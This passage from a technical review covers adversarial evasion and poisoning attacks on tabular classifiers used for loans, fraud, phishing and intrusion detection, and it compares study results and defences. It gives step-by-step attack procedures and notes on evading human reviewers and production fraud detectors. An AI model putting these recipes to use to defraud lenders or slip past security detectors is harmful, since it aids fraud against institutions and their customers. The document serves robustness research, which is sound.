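LowProFool, the 2019 attack by Ballet and colleagues, multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's importance before measuring the total change. It then searches for a row that the model mislabels and whose weighted total is low. If income has an importance of 0.9 and the number of accounts has an importance of 0.1, the same shift counts nine times as much in income. Income gets the higher weight because a loan officer is assumed to look at it first.

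This may help an attacker get past a human reviewer, but it does not make the row valid. LowProFool treats every feature as a continuous number and enforces no relations between features. The 2024 experiment described below counted only valid rows, and LowProFool lowered accuracy in one of 20 combinations of dataset and model, by 0.3 percentage points.

### Penalties and repairs

Constrained PGD (CPGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. CPGD adds the penalties for two rules if the row must obey both, and uses the smaller penalty if obeying either one is enough. It then follows the gradient of the loss minus the total penalty.

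For example, a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, and open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of min(4, 20) + 2 = 6. Gradient steps that reduce the penalty move the term towards 36 and the two account counts towards each other.

Penalties rarely produce an exact equality, because a step of finite size stops short or overshoots. A repair operator then recomputes any feature that a formula determines. For example, suppose an applicant has a mortgage of 10, card debt of 3 and total debt of 13, in thousands of euros. A gradient step lowers card debt to 2.5 and total debt to 12. The parts now add up to 12.5, so the penalty is |12 − 12.5| = 0.5, and the repair sets the total to 12.5.

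If the model relies mainly on total debt, the repair undoes half of the reduction the attack had just made. A repair can also break another rule that involves the total, or push the row outside the budget. An attack therefore still has to check the final row's label, whether it meets the constraints, and its distance from the original.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, found CPGD surprisingly weak and suspected that its step sizes were one of the causes. Their formula for the original schedule supports this. With the ten iterations used in their experiment, the first step is a tenth of the perturbation budget, and each later step is a tenth of the one before. If the attack scales every gradient to length 1, as L2 attacks usually do, the ten steps add up to only about a ninth of the budget.

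Their replacement, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it only when progress stalls. It also carries over part of the previous move, repairs the row in every round, and runs from two starting points, the original row and a random row within the budget. In many cases, removing the adaptive step weakened the attack more than removing any other component. Against TabNet on hospital data, for instance, robust accuracy was 42.3% without it and 10.2% with it. Repairing in every round mattered only on the loan data, which has non-linear relations.

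### Rules mined from the data

CPGD and CAPGD need someone to write down the rules. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, uses database software to extract them from the training data. The software looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that cannot hold for any pair of rows. One such rule might be that no two people have the same education level but different years of schooling. The software accepts a rule if it fails for at most 1% of pairs, so that a few faulty records don't make it reject a real pattern.

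CaFA first runs TabPGD, a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range and rounds integer features to whole numbers. For a categorical feature, TabPGD adds up the gradients over all iterations and switches to the category with the largest total. An optional extension repeatedly freezes the least useful feature and reruns the attack, so that fewer features change. Finally, if the row breaks a rule mined from the data, a general-purpose logic solver frees up to half of the features and finds values that satisfy every rule.

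The solver ignores the classifier, so it can undo an evasion. On the phishing data, it raised the share of rows that obeyed the rules from 19.4% to 88.5%, but lowered the share that fooled the model from 99.8% to 78.5%. The share that did both, called the feasible success rate, rose from 19.3% to 67.0%. The table compares this rate with those of other attacks on a multilayer perceptron. MOEVA is an evolutionary search, described below.

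| Dataset | PGD | CPGD | MOEVA | CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 0.3% | 3.4% | 43.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 4.9% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 28.4% |
| Census income | 3.5% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 32.5% |

The comparison favours CaFA somewhat, since the mined rules define what counts as feasible and CaFA has a solver built for them. But plain PGD followed by the same solver reached only 2.3%, 14.1% and 8.5%, so the table-specific steps matter.

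These results also bear on a dispute over whether constraints alone protect models. Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded that they do, because attacks on phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time under rules mined with an older algorithm. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% under rules of the same type. However, those rules are very permissive: on the bank data, they caught only 7.9% of rows that the researchers had deliberately made invalid, compared with 75.1% for the denial constraints. When Ben-Tov and colleagues moved from a poor set of denial constraints to the best one, CaFA's success on the bank data fell from about 78% to about 30%. Accurate rules therefore do limit an attacker, though a good attack still succeeds fairly often.

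The researchers tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages by hand, each to match its altered row, and about 55% of the pages evaded the detector. The version of CaFA without mined rules, which only limited how many features it changed, did as well as the full system, because even the better mined rules missed subtle links between different proportions of hyperlinks.

### Four datasets with known rules

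Much of the other evidence comes from four datasets for which researchers wrote the rules by hand.

| Dataset | Each row describes | Rows | Features | Relations | Attacker starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | A web address | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses (50%) |
| LCLD | A Lending Club loan | 1,220,092 | 28 | about 10, mostly non-linear | Loans not repaid (20%) |
| WIDS | An intensive-care patient | 91,713 | 186 | about 30, linear | Patients who died (8.6%) |
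| CTU | Network traffic at a university | 198,128 | 756 | 360, linear | Botnet traffic (0.7%) |

Half of the URL rules are simple inequalities, such as the hostname being no longer than the whole address, and half are "if … then" rules. In CTU the attacker can alter 432 features but cannot reduce the number of connections, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes. WIDS is the least convincing as a security problem because it is hard to see who would gain from making a dying patient look likely to survive. It is more useful as a test of how well attacks work on medical data.

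### The 2024 experiment with CAPGD

Simonetto and colleagues introduced CAPGD and tested it on these datasets against five network designs. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a way of weighting inputs by their relevance to one another. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns to switch off unneeded features, and VIME first trains on rows without labels. The attacker could move each row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, and an altered row that broke any rule counted as a failed attack.

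Each accuracy figure covers only the class the attacker starts from. The clean accuracy of 93.6% on URL is therefore the share of phishing addresses the model detects, and doesn't reflect how many legitimate ones it flags. The table shows some of the results, including those for MOEVA and for CAA, which combines CAPGD with MOEVA.

| Dataset and model | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
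| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| CTU, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

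CAPGD cut the accuracy of the URL TabTransformer to 10.9%, whereas testing with CPGD alone, with the same access and budget, would have suggested that the model was robust. Across all models and datasets, CAPGD succeeded on every row where CPGD or LowProFool did, and on 6,597 more where both failed.

The choice of network also makes a large difference. On LCLD, RLN and STG catch about the same share of bad loans before the attack, but afterward RLN catches 0.2% and STG 55.5%. STG may be more robust because it ignores many features, which leaves the attacker fewer to exploit, but the experiment did not test this.

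On CTU, CAPGD failed against all five models, even with more iterations. Simonetto and colleagues report that the attack weakens as the number of constraints grows and as each constraint involves more features.

### MOEVA and the combined attack

MOEVA, introduced in 2021 together with CPGD, uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. It keeps a population of altered versions of the original row. In each generation, it combines and randomly changes them to produce new candidates, then rates every candidate on the model's score for the true label, the distance from the original row, and the total violation of the rules. The best candidates go on to the next generation.

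Because MOEVA keeps the three ratings separate, it can retain both a candidate that fools the model but breaks a rule and one that obeys every rule but does not yet fool the model. Combining the two can produce a row that fools the model and obeys every rule. MOEVA needs only the model's scores, so it also works on tree ensembles. Researchers have since used the combined attack against XGBoost and tabular foundation models. With the 2024 settings, 100 generations of 100 new candidates, MOEVA needs about 10,000 scores for each row it attacks.

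This makes MOEVA slow. Attacking RLN on the LCLD rows took it 50 seconds, while CAPGD took one second. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) therefore runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails, which takes ten seconds for RLN on LCLD. CAA is also stronger than either method alone, because each succeeds on rows that the other misses. Robust accuracy was lowest under CAA, or tied for lowest, in 19 of the 20 combinations.

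On CTU, all of the successful attacks come from MOEVA, and running CAPGD first only adds a little time. With 100 generations, MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and VIME's to 40.8%, but RLN's only from 97.8% to 94.0%. With 200 generations, both RLN and VIME dropped below 40%, and with 1,000 they reached zero. TabTransformer and STG stayed robust throughout.

CAA can also miss adversarial rows that exist. On LCLD, raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased STG's robust accuracy from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger budget allows every row that the smaller one does, so a perfect attack would do at least as well with it. Simonetto and colleagues say that inconsistencies between the range limits and the relations can lead CAA to invalid rows at large budgets. For some models, robust accuracy measured with CAA is therefore probably well above the true figure.

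### Kernel machines and peer-to-peer loans in 2026

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks and kernel machines, which compare a new row with each training row and add up the results, giving more weight to similar rows. They used five image datasets and the same kinds of phishing, bank and census data that CaFA was built around. They conclude that kernel machines lose accuracy more gradually than ordinarily trained networks as the attack budget grows, and that a newer variant, which learns which features matter, keeps most of this advantage.

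Yadav and colleagues used CaFA on the tables to keep the altered rows valid. Its rules cover types, ranges and relations, but not which features a person could actually change. For images, the researchers also ran a gradient-free attack, in case the kernel machines only looked robust because their gradients were uninformative. For tables, they relied on CaFA, which follows gradients. After TabNet's collapse on CTU, a gradient-free check would be worthwhile on the tables too.

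Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, limited the attacker's changes much more tightly. They used about 396,000 peer-to-peer loans from Lending Club and let the gradient attacks alter only four numbers: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance and the share of revolving credit in use. A fourth attack, which pushes random features to their minimum or maximum, could also swap the loan's purpose or the postcode for another valid category.

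The experiments did not enforce relations between features, so an attack could raise income without recalculating the debt-to-income ratio, the same impossible edit as in the three-tree example. FGSM and PGD could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range. Before the researchers removed implausible values, the median income was 64,000 dollars and the highest was 8.7 million, so the size of the allowed change in income depends heavily on the cutoff they chose.

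Under these limits, no model collapsed. The transformer caught 75.9% of defaults before the attacks, 65.6% under PGD and 50.5% under DeepFool. Logistic regression fell from 75.8% to 65.0% under PGD. These losses would be costly for a lender, but they are far smaller than RLN's fall to 0.2% on LCLD, which also consists of Lending Club loans. The two experiments differ in their models, budgets, attacks and the features the applicant can change, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Neither study measures how much money a change would cost the applicant.

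### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training adds attacked rows, with their correct labels, to the training data. The standard form generates new PGD attacks on the model throughout training. Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks this way and then attacked them with CAA. On LCLD, robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer and from zero to 63.0% for RLN. Clean accuracy also rose slightly for both. On CTU, VIME's robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 94.0%.

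Other networks gained little or lost most of their clean accuracy. VIME reached only 10.4% on LCLD. On the same dataset, STG's clean accuracy fell from 66.4% to 15.6% and TabNet's fell to zero, so TabNet no longer caught any bad loans. TabNet's clean accuracy on WIDS rose from 79.8% to 98.4%, but this figure covers only patients who died, so a model that predicted death for nearly everyone would score just as well.

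The peer-to-peer lending study shows another way the gains can mislead. Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training rows with attacked ones. After training on FGSM, the transformer caught 94.4% of defaults altered by FGSM but only 68.4% of unaltered defaults. The attack therefore made bad loans easier to detect, which would not help a borrower. The researchers explain that FGSM and PGD shift the features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise.

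A borrower who makes smaller changes avoids this giveaway. The neural network trained on FGSM caught 62.9% of defaults altered by DeepFool, compared with 75.1% for the network with ordinary training, partly because the FGSM-trained network labels fewer loans as defaults in general. On unaltered loans, FGSM training reduced the share of defaults the transformer caught from 75.9% to 68.4%. This loss does not show in its overall accuracy, which rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, because most loans are repaid.

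Training on a mixture of all four attacks gave more balanced results. The transformer then caught 75.0% of unaltered defaults, 75.6% under DeepFool and 95.4% under PGD, although the last figure is probably still due in part to the transformer recognizing the fixed shift. The same broad pattern appeared on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender.

A different defence adds features that are complicated functions of existing ones, so an attacker must satisfy more relations between features. Simonetto and colleagues found this as effective as adversarial retraining against their 2021 attacks. It may offer less protection against an attacker who knows the functions, because CAPGD's repair operator recomputes this kind of feature.

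*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared defences more broadly, using CAA to evaluate more than 200 models on the four datasets and a malware dataset. It combined ordinary and adversarial training with synthetic rows from six generators. No generator was always best. The simplest, which mixes half the features of one row with half those of another row from the same class, was best in seven of 20 comparisons. On the URL dataset, some models with ordinary training and synthetic rows were more robust than models with adversarial training alone.

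TabularBench also compared CAA with attacks that ignore the constraints. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to the unconstrained attacks was unrelated to robustness to CAA. A lender that used unconstrained PGD to choose between such models could easily pick one that is less robust to CAA.

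## Experiments in which the attacker only queries or copies the model

An attacker who cannot inspect the model may see its scores or only its labels, or may have to attack a surrogate model instead. None of these attacks needs the target's gradients, so they also apply to tree ensembles. Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from different assumptions about queries, constraints and data.

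### Estimating a gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replace the gradient with measurements. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function and not its slope. The attacker defines a loss f that falls as the model's score moves towards the wrong label, and adds a penalty for distance from the original row. The attack then repeats four steps:

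1. Pick a feature i at random.
2. Query the model twice, once with the feature raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h.
3. Estimate the slope as (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h, where eᵢ changes feature i alone.
4. Move the feature in the direction that lowers the total, and go on to another feature.

Estimating the full gradient once takes two queries per feature, so it takes far fewer queries for a typical table row than for an image. A row with 48 features needs 96 queries, while a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values and needs 536,406.

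Tree ensembles cause a different problem, because a small h may not cross a threshold. ZOO sets h to 0.0001, which suits a neural network. The refused applicant in the three-tree loan example has an income of 29, and the nearest income threshold is 30. Queries at 29.0001 and 28.9999 both return a score of −1.5, so the estimated slope is zero and gives the attacker no direction. With h = 1, the queries at 30 and 28 return 0.5 and −1.5, which gives a slope of 1 and the right direction. A useful h has to be about as large as the distance to a threshold. The attacker does not know this distance, and it differs from column to column.

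### Searching for the boundary with labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that real systems rarely reveal their scores. Their Boundary Attack needs only labels, and it works backwards from a row that already gets the wrong label:

1. Start from any row that the model labels as the attacker wants. A fraudster could use an ordinary legitimate payment.
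2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original row the same.
3. If the label is still the desired one, take a small step towards the original row. Keep each step only if the desired label survives.
4. Adjust the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps survive, and repeat until progress stops.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also uses the information in the failed steps. Each round begins with a binary search between the current row and the original, which lands just on the desired side of the boundary. The attack then tries B random directions u around that point and averages them, counting a direction as positive if it leads to the desired label and negative if it does not:

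g ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu)·u, with φ = +1 or −1.

The average points roughly away from the boundary, into the region with the desired label. HopSkipJump jumps in that direction, halving the jump if it overshoots, and starts the next round. On a standard set of small colour photographs, its median L2 distance from the original image after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

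A binary search works well even when the score is flat. Suppose the attacker knows that the lender approves an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 41. The lender also approves the midpoint, 35, then 32 and 30.5, but refuses 29.75. Four queries have located the threshold between 29.75 and 30.5, although the score has no slope anywhere. However, the mathematical guarantee for HopSkipJump assumes a smooth score, which tree ensembles lack, so against them the attack may settle on a row that is further away than necessary.

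Both methods start from a row that already succeeds, so a success rate near 100% is almost guaranteed when there is no limit on distance. The informative result is how much of the row had to change.

### Apparent robustness in security classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the effect of flat scores. They attacked random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets, covering phishing addresses and three kinds of network traffic. The attacker could shift every feature by up to a set budget, which ranged from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Alongside ZOO and HopSkipJump, they ran Square Attack, which changes a random block of features by the full budget and keeps the change if the score gets worse for the defender. The table shows accuracy averaged over the budgets, so a higher figure means a weaker attack.

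| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Encrypted traffic, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
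| Encrypted traffic, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

A test with ZOO alone would have made the phishing XGBoost model look almost perfectly robust. ZOO failed on the phishing data even though it used 980 queries per row at each budget, against 150 for Square Attack, and raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. Square Attack also uses the model's scores, but its jumps are large enough to cross thresholds. HopSkipJump had only eight rounds with 20 random directions each, and it did worst relative to Square Attack on the tables with many features. On a fourth dataset, with ten features, the two attacks' results were within 0.06 of each other.

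ZOO got more usable information from random forests. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging across trees, which makes the score change in smaller and more frequent steps.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger to a detector in real use, because the attacks were not limited to valid feature values. The researchers describe the 48 phishing features as mostly taking two or three values. A 0/1 feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest budget moves it by at most 0.15, to a value that no web address produces. Rounding to the nearest valid value would undo every such change. Accuracy also falls when the attack makes a legitimate address look like phishing, which a phisher has no reason to do.

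Enlarging the phishing training set by a quarter with rows generated by Square Attack raised XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The same change made the random forest trained on the phishing data slightly easier to attack.

### Adapting image attacks to loan applications and fraud

Some failures come from the attack software. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a 2021 study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues ran a widely used software library's versions of ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump against XGBoost. Their data were 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features, and the rejected applications stood in for fraud. The attacker tried to get 82 correctly rejected applications approved.

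As supplied, all three attacks failed on every application. The lender's model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192, a threshold chosen to catch most bad loans, but the library used a threshold of 0.5. An attack that lowered the risk score from 0.7 to 0.49 therefore stopped and recorded a success, although the lender would still refuse the loan. Once the researchers supplied the right threshold, every attack succeeded on every application. For ZOO, they also replaced the loss, which had compared the scores of the two classes, with max(p − 0.192, 0), where p is the risk score.

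An attacker who sees only the lender's decisions would not have this problem, because those decisions already reflect the threshold. ZOO's attacker has to know the threshold or work it out from scores and decisions together.

The corrected attacks still produced impossible rows. Of the values that HopSkipJump generated, 87% were invalid for their feature, compared with 48% for the Boundary Attack and under 2% for ZOO. Cartella and colleagues then corrected types and categories each time an attack changed a row, and blocked changes to credit history, age, guarantors, and personal status and sex. The success rate stayed at 100%, but the researchers enforced no relations between features and set no maximum distance from the original row, so this rate is little evidence of how effective the two label-only attacks are.

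The number of altered fields is more informative. The researchers assumed that a human reviewer would check ten of the 20 features, and they redefined distance so that the attack preferred features the reviewer ignores but the model relies on. This cut the Boundary Attack's changes to checked fields from 592 to 214 across all the applications. When the attacks were also barred from changing the fixed features, ZOO altered about two checked fields per application and HopSkipJump about five. In one case, ZOO lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's current account, a field that a bank might well verify.

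ZOO's success here is surprising given its failure against XGBoost in 2026. The difference may be due to the size of the probing step, to correcting every trial row to whole numbers and valid categories, which forces larger moves, or both.

### Valid categories in the AURORA tests

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show what happens when an image attack treats a category as a number. They built AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks with and without validity rules. They attacked 1,000 network flows, targeting a CatBoost model (a boosted tree ensemble) trained to sort flows into benign traffic and three kinds of network attack. The model used four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state.

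Unconstrained HopSkipJump changed the prediction for 81.8% of the flows, but it gave the one-hot columns for connection state, which can hold only 0 or 1, values as high as 247,739. A likely cause is that the attack drew its starting points from one range shared by all columns, as it would for pixels. The constrained version rounded byte counts to whole numbers and kept only the largest entry in each group of one-hot columns. This made every category valid, and the rate fell to 42.9%. The same rules cut the Boundary Attack's rate from 68.8% to 9.4%. ZOO changed no predictions with or without them.

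These rates count any change of label, including benign flows misclassified as attacks, but an intruder wants malicious flows classified as benign. When the researchers aimed the constrained attacks at the benign label, HopSkipJump succeeded on 48.3% of the 737 malicious flows and the Boundary Attack on 12.2%. A2PM, a method designed for tabular data, reached 84.5%. It changes numbers by preset proportions and swaps categories within predefined combinations, so its changes stay within valid values. It was also about a thousand times faster than HopSkipJump.

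AURORA applies its rules only after an attack has finished, so a correction can push a row back across the decision boundary. Cartella and colleagues made their corrections during the search and lost no successful attacks. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to timing alone, but Silva and colleagues themselves propose enforcing validity at every step. AURORA's rules also cover only types and categories, not whether an intruder can choose the connection state or whether that state fits the protocol and byte count.

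The result was starker for an earlier version of the tool, tested on 100 flows with more features. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) reports that validity rules cut HopSkipJump's rate from 76% to 5% against CatBoost and from 100% to zero against a neural network.

AURORA also gives less weight to successes that lie too far from the original row, which lowered the unconstrained success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. This penalty depends heavily on how the data are scaled. In the earlier tests, one unscaled feature raised the permitted distance to about 1.3 million, so the penalty did not reduce HopSkipJump's 76% success rate against CatBoost, even though the rows were invalid.

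### What unlimited queries buy

Few of these experiments realistically limit the attacker's queries. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) counted the queries used to attack four kinds of tree ensemble. The three datasets covered Twitter users labelled as hateful or not (115 features), intensive-care patients (74) and video transmissions (23). Experts decided which features the attacker could change, and the attacks kept values valid. After each change, a regression model filled in plausible values for patient features that depend on others in complicated ways.

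The ranges below run across the four target models. The last two columns show transfer attacks, which query the target once per row.

| Dataset | Boundary Attack: queries, success | HopSkipJump: queries, success | Transfer, random features | Transfer, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 275–310, 100% | about 120,000, 100% | 3–14% | 20–86% |
| Patients | 902–3,532, 99–100% | 119,000–122,000, 98–99% | 8–21% | 16–49% |
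| Video | 58,000–60,000, 66–83% | 16,000–118,000, 50–68% | 50% | 50–51% |

In the image experiments, HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, but here it needed more on two datasets. Most of HopSkipJump's count comes from its settings, since fifty rounds with 500√t random directions in round t add up to about 119,500 queries. The count therefore shows how long the researchers let the attack run, and a success might need far fewer queries.

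The Boundary Attack needed only a few hundred queries on the Twitter data, but its altered rows were easy to detect. The query attacks changed around 103 features per user on that dataset, while the transfer attacks changed about seven. Itzhakev and colleagues trained anomaly detectors separately on the genuine rows of each class and checked every altered row against the class it had moved into. Both detectors flagged every Boundary Attack row while flagging at most 2% of genuine rows. HopSkipJump's rows were harder to detect, and neither detector flagged any that had moved into the "hateful" class.

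A fraudster could hardly send 120,000 test payments. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump paper cites a 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's image service, and even at that rate, attacking one row would take more than an hour. The same researchers note that an operator can treat a burst of similar queries as a sign of fraud. Label-only attacks are especially exposed to this because they work at the decision boundary, and a large share of their trial rows falls on the wrong side of it. A card issuer would see a long run of nearly identical payments and block many of them. MOEVA, which uses thousands of scores per row, would face the same obstacle.

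Unlike an attacker, a defender can query its own model freely and see every score. Itzhakev and colleagues consider query attacks practical for defenders testing their own models, but expect a real attacker to prefer transfer attacks.

### Attacking a copy

A transfer attack moves the work to a model the attacker owns. In the version that Itzhakev and colleagues tested, the attacker proceeds as follows:

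1. Train a neural network on labelled rows with the same columns as the target's data.
2. Rank the features by importance, using a tree ensemble trained for the purpose.
3. Change the two most important features, and one correlated feature for each, along the surrogate's gradient. Correct any invalid values.
4. If the surrogate's label has not flipped, add the next two features and try again.
5. Submit the finished row to the target.

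Success against the target depended more on which features the attack changed than on how well it fooled the surrogate. On the Twitter data, every version fooled the surrogate on 98.9% of rows. When the attack picked features at random, 13.7% of rows also fooled a gradient-boosted target, compared with 85.7% when it used a random forest's ranking. The surrogate is a smooth network and the target is a set of trees, so changing a feature that the trees rarely use can flip the surrogate's prediction without affecting the target's.

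In the video results, all 20 combinations of attack and target succeeded on 49.5% to 50.6% of the attacked rows, half of which came from each class. The most likely explanation is that the attacks flipped nearly all rows of one class and almost none of the other. If so, the result's value to an attacker depends entirely on which class was flipped.

Transfer is also quick to repeat. The researchers put the time to produce one altered row at about 244 seconds, against 518 for the query attacks. Nearly all of the 244 seconds went on training the surrogate and the ranking model, so further rows need only a few seconds each.

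The attacker had nearly ideal data. The surrogate learned from as many rows as the target did, up to 62,848, from the same source and with identical columns. The researchers also duplicated rows of the rarer class before dividing the data between target and attacker, so both could have copies of the same row. They attacked only rows that both models had classified correctly, which excluded 31% of the patient rows.

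Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make an even stronger assumption in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same 284,807 card payments, a dataset that *FraudBench* also uses. They then attacked the regression with a single gradient-sign step and passed the successful rows to the forest. Of the 36 frauds that got past the regression, 34 also got past the forest, a transfer rate of 94%.

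The 36 were only about two in five of the frauds that the regression had originally caught, so the attack succeeded on fewer than 40% overall. An attacker with the regression might do better. Fok and colleagues found that larger steps did not fool the regression more often, but a long enough step against the weights of a linear classifier evades it from any starting point. Rounding may have made the gradient exactly zero for payments that the model scored as certain fraud.

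It is less clear that an attacker could make the changes. Each feature moved by 2.2 in its own units. The payment amount dropped from 19.73 to 17.53, which any purchaser could manage. The other main features are principal components, which are weighted mixtures of original columns that the card company kept secret. A shift of 2.2 is several standard deviations for the smallest of them, and a purchaser cannot set any of them directly. The experiment shows that two models trained on the same rows share weaknesses, but it does not establish whether any payment could exploit them.

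Only Cartella and colleagues tested transfer against a working system. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a production fraud detector whose details they kept confidential. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than before and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without human review. This success rate was below those seen in the laboratory, even though the researchers assumed the attacker had the training data. The attack on the surrogate may have stopped too early, since a row that barely passes one model can easily fail another. They proposed aiming for a lower risk score on the surrogate to leave a margin.

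None of these studies measures how much transfer rates fall when the attacker has worse data. A fraudster might have only a few hundred payments from another country, with some columns missing, and not know how the issuer computes the rest. The published transfer rates, for both regression and neural-network surrogates, are best read as estimates for an insider or someone with a leaked dataset.

### Generative attackers

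Another group of attacks trains a network to produce adversarial rows, so the attacker does not have to run a new search for each one. IDSGAN, an attack on intrusion detectors cited in a review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, began a line of methods based on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The generator takes a malicious traffic record and random noise, and outputs an altered record. The target detector labels a mixture of altered and normal records, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to reproduce those labels. Training then adjusts the generator until the discriminator classifies its records as normal.

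The discriminator acts as a surrogate that keeps learning as the attack improves. IDSGAN imposes a mutability constraint by leaving unchanged the features that make each type of intrusion work, but this does not guarantee that the remaining features are consistent with one another.

Once trained, the generator can alter a new record in a single pass without further queries. The attacker does query the detector earlier, to label the training records, and an operator could notice those queries. None of the comparisons by Itzhakev, Rajhans and Silva and their colleagues includes a generative attacker, so they don't show whether generation works better than search. A fair test would divide the number of labels used in training by the number of records attacked, because a generator that needs more queries per record than search for ten intrusions could need fewer for ten thousand.

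## Experiments with wrong labels and added rows in training data

In experiments, an attacker who flips a tenth of the training labels can severely damage a random forest, but few people outside an organisation could change that many. A more plausible source of wrong labels is fraud that a detector misses, which then enters its next training set as legitimate payments.

### What the attacker wants and can change

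An attacker may want to shift a classifier's errors towards one class, rather than lower overall accuracy (indiscriminate poisoning) or flip a chosen prediction (targeted poisoning). For example, a fraudster gains if the classifier labels more frauds as legitimate.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes a 2025 experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels at random cut the share of frauds detected from 88% to 47%. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, missing those extra frauds would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

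Attackers also differ in what they can alter. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only features, and attacks that change both or insert invented rows. For a table, it also matters whether the row already exists. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data. Editing a stored row requires access to the victim's records, and someone with that access could probably change the labels too.

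### Choosing the most damaging row

Optimised poisoning is a problem on two levels. The attacker picks the poisoned rows P, and the victim then fits a model to the clean rows T and the poisoned rows together:

choose P to maximise L_val(θ(P)), where θ(P) minimises L_train(θ; T ∪ P).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_train for its loss on the training rows and L_val for its loss on a separate validation set. The problem is difficult because each candidate P leads to a different fitted model.

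One false row can change the decisions of a very simple lending model that sets its threshold halfway between the average income of refused applicants and that of approved applicants. With refused incomes of 10, 20 and 30 and approved incomes of 50, 60 and 70 (in thousands of euros), the threshold is 40. If the attacker adds one refused applicant with income v, the threshold becomes 37.5 + v/8, so each extra 8,000 euros in v raises it by 1,000 euros. At v = 120, the threshold is 52.5, and the model refuses the applicant who earns 50.

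Biggio and colleagues worked out the same kind of slope for support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places its boundary so that the margin between the classes is as wide as possible, and only the rows on or inside the margin, called support vectors, determine where it goes. The attack has five steps:

1. Copy a row from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the SVM with this row included.
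3. Calculate how a small change in the row's features would change the validation loss.
4. Move the row a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most.
5. Update the SVM and repeat until the loss stops rising.

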